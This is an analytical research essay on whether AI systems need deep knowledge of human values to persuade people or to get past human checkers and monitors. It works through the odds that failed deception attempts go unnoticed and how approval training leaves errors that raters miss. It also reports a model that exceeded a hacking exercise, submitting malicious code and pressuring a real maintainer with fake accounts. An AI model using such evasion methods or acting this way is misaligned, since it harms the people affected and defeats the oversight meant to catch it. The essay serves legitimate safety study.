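If persuasion depended on knowing a person's values, chatbots should be much more persuasive when they have information about that person. Jiang and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. In debates, GPT-4 was as persuasive as human opponents and became more persuasive when it received personal information about its opponent. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages tailored to the individual were little more persuasive than generic ones.

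Companies can also make a chatbot more persuasive without any information about the individual. According to *AI Watchdog*, better instructions or further training can do this, though they sometimes make the chatbot less factually accurate. For political messages at least, a good general argument may account for most of the persuasive effect. But writing such an argument requires some idea of what most readers find convincing, so it remains an open question what the chatbot has learned about people in general.

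### Is this still shallow steering?

The long-term recommenders mostly fit the definition of shallow steering. Spotify's system predicts further into the future than X's does, but both predict behavior. Spotify's could predict that someone will listen to a podcast every morning without any information about whether they would be glad of the habit.

The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. The thumbs-up signal and the A/B test recorded only reactions, but to validate someone's doubts about their marriage or career, the model had to write about what that person feared and hoped for. Its training on human writing had given it a great deal of information about such fears and hopes before any user rated a reply.

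The model that Williams and colleagues trained could also have used a very simple rule to choose whom to encourage. But when the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence about how it chose its replies, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

Jiang's results are the clearest departure from shallow steering. The assistants chose their arguments using information about what a customer cared about, which meets the definition of a representation of values even though the information came from a single sentence. A one-line instruction was enough to produce this behavior, and the models had not learned it from customers' reactions during the experiment. GPT-5.4-mini had the same information about the customer but used it in the customer's favor.

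Chatbots are poor evidence that a system can steer people without information about their values, because they start with so much of it. Repeating the experiment by Williams and colleagues with meaningless codes in place of the users' descriptions could test whether they need it. If the chatbot still learned to target the vulnerable 2%, it would have done so without information about what those users were like, though it would still be using information about people in general to write its replies.

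## Would getting past careful human checking need a deeper model of people?

An AI system trying to get past careful checkers would need more information about them than a website needs about its customers. The extra information would mostly be about what checkers look at and what makes them suspicious, rather than what they value. The system could not safely gather it by trial and error on the checkers, but it might not have to, because language models learn from human writing and then from human ratings.

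### How checkers differ from customers

The argument from shallow steering assumes that what works on users also works on people checking an AI system. There are at least five reasons to doubt this.

A website can test each version of a page on many visitors. Detecting a rise in sign-ups from 10% to 11%, for example, takes 14,700 visitors per version. An AI system under investigation may get only one attempt, with a dozen people.

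A website also loses very little when an attempt fails. A reader who ignores a headline forgets it, but an auditor who catches a false statement may shut the system down, retrain it or go back over its earlier work. The auditor will also read the next hundred statements more suspiciously, so what earlier attempts revealed about this person may no longer hold.

A small average shift in behavior is enough for a website with millions of users. But making each auditor 0.4 percentage points more likely to approve something, roughly the effect of Facebook's voting reminder, would achieve almost nothing. A system that has to escape notice must succeed every time, often with several people at once. The most aggressive screen that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested got 42% of people to accept an identity-theft protection plan. If a trick had the same chance of fooling each of three checkers independently,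 it would fool all three only about 7% of the time. But checkers with the same training and tools tend to overlook the same things. If the overlap were complete, the chance would stay at 42%.

Dark patterns such as obstruction and hidden information depend on a website company's control of the screen. An auditor checking an AI system can choose the questions, open the records and use software that the system had no part in making. People lose much of this advantage if they check the system's work by reading its own summary.

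Finally, customers are usually busy with something else and never meet each other, while auditors look for problems and compare notes. Auditors can ask a system the same question on two different days and see whether the answers match. Kugler and colleagues found that paying attention is not a complete defense, but the people in their experiment worked alone and had no warning.

All five differences are matters of degree. A checker who rates hundreds of chatbot replies a day, alone and against the clock, works more like a hurried shopper. Evidence from dark patterns may apply fairly well to that person, but it is a much poorer guide to an investigation by several people with plenty of time and access to the records.

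### The risk of learning from failed attempts

Suppose a system tries to learn by trial and error what its checkers will miss, and the checkers have a 1% chance of noticing each failed attempt. The chance that they notice none of 300 failures is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The table shows this chance for other numbers of failures and other detection rates.

| Chance of noticing each failure | 10 failures | 100 failures | 300 failures | 1,000 failures |
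|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

So checkers who miss 99 failures out of 100 still have a better than even chance of catching at least one of the first 69.

Three hundred failures is a realistic number. By the formula for A/B tests, it takes about 29 attempts with each approach to tell one that works 40% of the time from one that works 10% of the time. Comparing ten approaches, where one works 40% of the time and the rest 10%, would produce about 250 failures, and the chance that they all go unnoticed is about 8%. Even then, the best approach would fail 60% of the time. Websites test for much smaller differences, such as 10% against 11%, and detecting one of those would produce more than 26,000 failures.

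These figures assume that people act on the failures they notice. AI systems often make innocent mistakes, and a failed attempt to mislead someone can look like one. If checkers dismiss nine out of ten noticed failures as ordinary errors, the effective rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 failures would all go unpunished.

The calculation also assumes that every failure is equally likely to be detected. Suppose instead that half the checkers never notice anything and the other half notice 2% of failures. The average is still 1%, but if a single checker sees all 300 failures, the chance that they all go unnoticed is about 50%. Rotating checkers would bring it back to about 5%.

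Trial and error is riskier than the table suggests, because failures that nobody notices at the time can stay in a system's logs. One later discovery may then expose all of them, much as Amazon's old test results helped the FTC.

### Knowing what people object to

If experimenting on alert checkers is so risky, a system would have to get its knowledge of them some other way. Checkers' values concern what actually happens, but their objections depend on what they see. A system that only had to avoid objections could therefore use a reaction model, *P*(objection | what the checker sees), without representing why checkers object or whether they would be horrified by what they don't see.

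Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gives an extreme example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. An imaginary device called the Outcome Pump brings about whatever future its user specifies. As a safety measure, it has a Regret Button, and the device makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. When something goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and crushes them first. Because nobody pressed the button, the outcome scores very well by the device's standard. The only fact about the user that the device needed to represent was whether they pressed the button.

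Passing a real check is harder than getting someone to press a button, and it gets harder as the check becomes less predictable. A cook who knows that the health inspector only measures the refrigerator's temperature can pass by keeping it cold, without knowing anything about food poisoning. If the inspector may look at anything and ask any question, the cook has to know roughly what a good inspector knows about safe food. Similarly, passing a fixed checklist requires knowing only a narrow set of objections, which is easy to learn. An open-ended review requires broader knowledge of objections, because people mostly object to new things based on what they care about.

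This gives some support to the common assumption in discussions of AI risk. Getting past unpredictable, open-ended checks would probably take a good understanding of people, including a fair knowledge of their values. But a system that needs such an understanding may already have it.

### What training already supplies

People write down their objections in product reviews, court judgments, letters of complaint and audit reports. A language model trained on this text has a lot of information about what people object to before any checker examines it. It can list things that would alarm auditors without running experiments on them.

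This text contains little about how a particular team works, especially if the team keeps its procedures private. It also mainly describes deceptions that were discovered, since people can't report a fraud they missed. A model could therefore learn much more from it about what people notice than about what they overlook.

Training on human approval can fill some of that gap. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation. Training like this removes most of the differences between customers and checkers. The model gets a huge number of attempts, a bad rating leads only to a small adjustment, and the training rewards a better average. The model also writes everything the rater reads, and the rater may be in a hurry. Failures don't have to stay hidden, since a rater who notices one just provides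 more training data, so the calculation about 300 failed attempts doesn't apply.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes estimated how cheaply a company could buy such attempts. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of conversation with an AI, or 30 million ten-minute conversations, after which people could report their opinions. That is enough for about 1,000 A/B tests with 14,700 people per version. Barnes also warned that a company could end up with a persuasive system without wanting one, because training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

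A model can come to get a larger share of its errors past human raters without reasoning about the raters at all. Suppose that 1,000 replies contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and that raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 of the 100. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, the next 1,000 replies contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The model now makes half as many errors, but equally careful raters catch only 9 of the 50, or 18%.

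Similarly, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that, to score well on tasks, current AI systems routinely take unintended actions such as playing down problems or writing code that works only on the cases a test includes.

Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers a broad definition that covers any output that is false or leads people to false beliefs, whether or not the system intended to mislead them. This avoids hard questions about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions, although the review warns that it may also give up useful tools of analysis. The checker misses the same error whether or not the system intended to mislead. But intent matters a lot when looking for the cause, because searching the system's reasoning for a plan will turn up nothing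 if there never was one.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, what a model learns about hurried raters helps it only with checkers who resemble them. An auditor with more time, better tools or a different specialty will notice different things, and a developer who suspects a problem can change how the ratings are done before training again. Second, training on approval favors whatever raters like or fail to notice, which may not be what an AI with its own goals would aim for. Such training therefore explains how flawed work gets past people much better than it explains how an AI would achieve a particular goal.

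### Three views of how much an AI must know

Some arguments about AI risk imply that influence requires deep knowledge of people. On this view, an AI too confused to tell what people wanted would blunder when dealing with them, and people would stop it long before it became powerful. Barnes similarly argues that because our ancestors had a lot to gain from manipulating each other and a lot to lose from falling for it, people should have evolved to have few weaknesses that a stranger can easily exploit.

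Barnes cites some evidence for this. Attempts to persuade American voters seem to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their political leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. MKUltra, a secret American program to develop extreme forms of manipulation, had little success, though Barnes had the impression that its research was not especially careful.

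The evolutionary argument is compatible with the success of dark patterns. Barnes applies it to important actions and brief contact with someone untrustworthy. Our ancestors never faced decisions like cancelling a subscription, and overlooking a small link rarely does much harm. If this is right, the dark-pattern evidence comes from the kind of decision on which people are least protected, and checkers who take their task seriously should be much harder to influence.

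The opposite view is that shallow knowledge of people is enough. Barnes also finds this partly plausible, guessing that persuading most people is largely a matter of standard tactics, confident language, and a show of sympathy and shared identity. Machine learning should be good at all of these, and none of them requires a carefully built argument. Software could also compare millions of conversations with similar people, which no human persuader can do, and find which tactics work on whom without an explanation of why they work.

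Barnes's estimates show how much a warning might matter. In the most demanding case, someone is told beforehand that they will talk to an AI that can fake images and may be lying. The AI counts as highly persuasive if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that AI could become this persuasive well before it could plan strategically over long periods.

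Barnes gave twice that probability, 30%, to an AI companion that influences someone about as much as an opinionated partner would, and another 30% to an assistant that earns trust by being reliable on everyday matters its user can check. The user then also believes it on matters they can't check, and eventually lets it filter their news. Barnes called all these numbers "very made-up", but they still suggest that the greater danger to careful people is a system they have gradually stopped checking, which a one-off test of their alertness wouldn't reveal.

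*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, focuses on what training selects rather than what an AI knows. It argues that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe if the measures leave out what matters. Training can also produce patterns of behavior that expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. Human checks are measures too, so on this account a system could become very good at satisfying them because training kept whatever satisfied them, as Upworthy's editors kept whichever headline got the most clicks. This process doesn't require a representation of values, but it does require a great many checks to select on.

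A third group of writers thinks that an AI will know plenty about people's values but that this knowledge gives it no motive to serve them. Rob Bensinger summarized the idea in 2013 as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold similar views. All three were associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

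Matthew Barnett challenged part of this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected an advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values, but they did say it would be hard to specify those values in a form that people could use. A usable specification would let people look up how good or bad any outcome is, whereas an AI that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, came close to providing such a specification, because people could ask it about an outcome and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. Barnett concludes that specifying values turned out to be easier than MIRI suggested, but does not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers.

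Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks making an AI's beliefs accurate is straightforward in theory, while shaping its preferences is hard. Barnett also quotes Soares, who recalled people arguing that an AI could learn about values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

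Others in the discussion argued about what the new knowledge was good for. One critic said that asking GPT-4 what is good is like phoning a stranger to ask. You get a reasonable answer, but the call does nothing to make a powerful AI act on it. A defender of Barnett replied that the stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it. Vojta Kovarik took a position between the two, writing that current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is getting more powerful ones to care *robustly*, so that they still care in new situations and under much stronger pressure to achieve a result.

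If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI would easily gain this deeper knowledge of people, it matters much less whether shallow knowledge would be enough, because the AI would have no reason to do without the deeper kind. The argument from shallow steering answers people who hope that a manipulative AI would give itself away by misunderstanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares never relied on that hope. For them, dark patterns and feeds would be a surprising but unimportant example of influence with very little knowledge.

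One commenter raised a problem for the whole exchange by asking how anybody could know that a language model only predicts people's preferences and doesn't share them. This is hard to settle by argument, but an experiment can at least compare a model's statements about an action with whether it takes that action.

### When a model states an objection and acts anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, made such a comparison after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately allowed and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. In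 the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains.

The maintainer was a human checker, and the pressure relied on a very general tendency in people to give way when several others seem to agree. It didn't depend on knowing what this maintainer valued.

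Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue. One clarification was that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

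With about four clarifications, the model's output described the attack, more often than not, as harmful and outside the exercise. But the clarifications did not make it attack less often, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 of them. A direct instruction not to attack worked far better, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the model could state the objection when asked, but the objection had no visible effect on what it did. This fits the view that knowledge of people's objections is easy to acquire and does not bring a motive to respect them, though the test is not quite clean. While working, the model often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, so it may not have been acting on the same information it used to answer the question. Its grounds for this were poor. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained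 instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants.

Other models behaved similarly, though how many depends on what the researchers asked. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, possibly because they were better at recognizing a test. All these results come from hacking exercises, where a model has some reason to expect that its targets are part of the exercise.

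For people who check AI systems, the model's answer to the separate question was a better guide to the harm than its reasoning during the task. This gives some support to Barnett's point that people can use a model's knowledge of values by asking for it. Monitoring the reasoning may be less dependable. In a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitoring system probably would not have raised an alarm, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has favored reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue, though they describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, such reasoning could get past a monitor even if the model had no information about the monitor.
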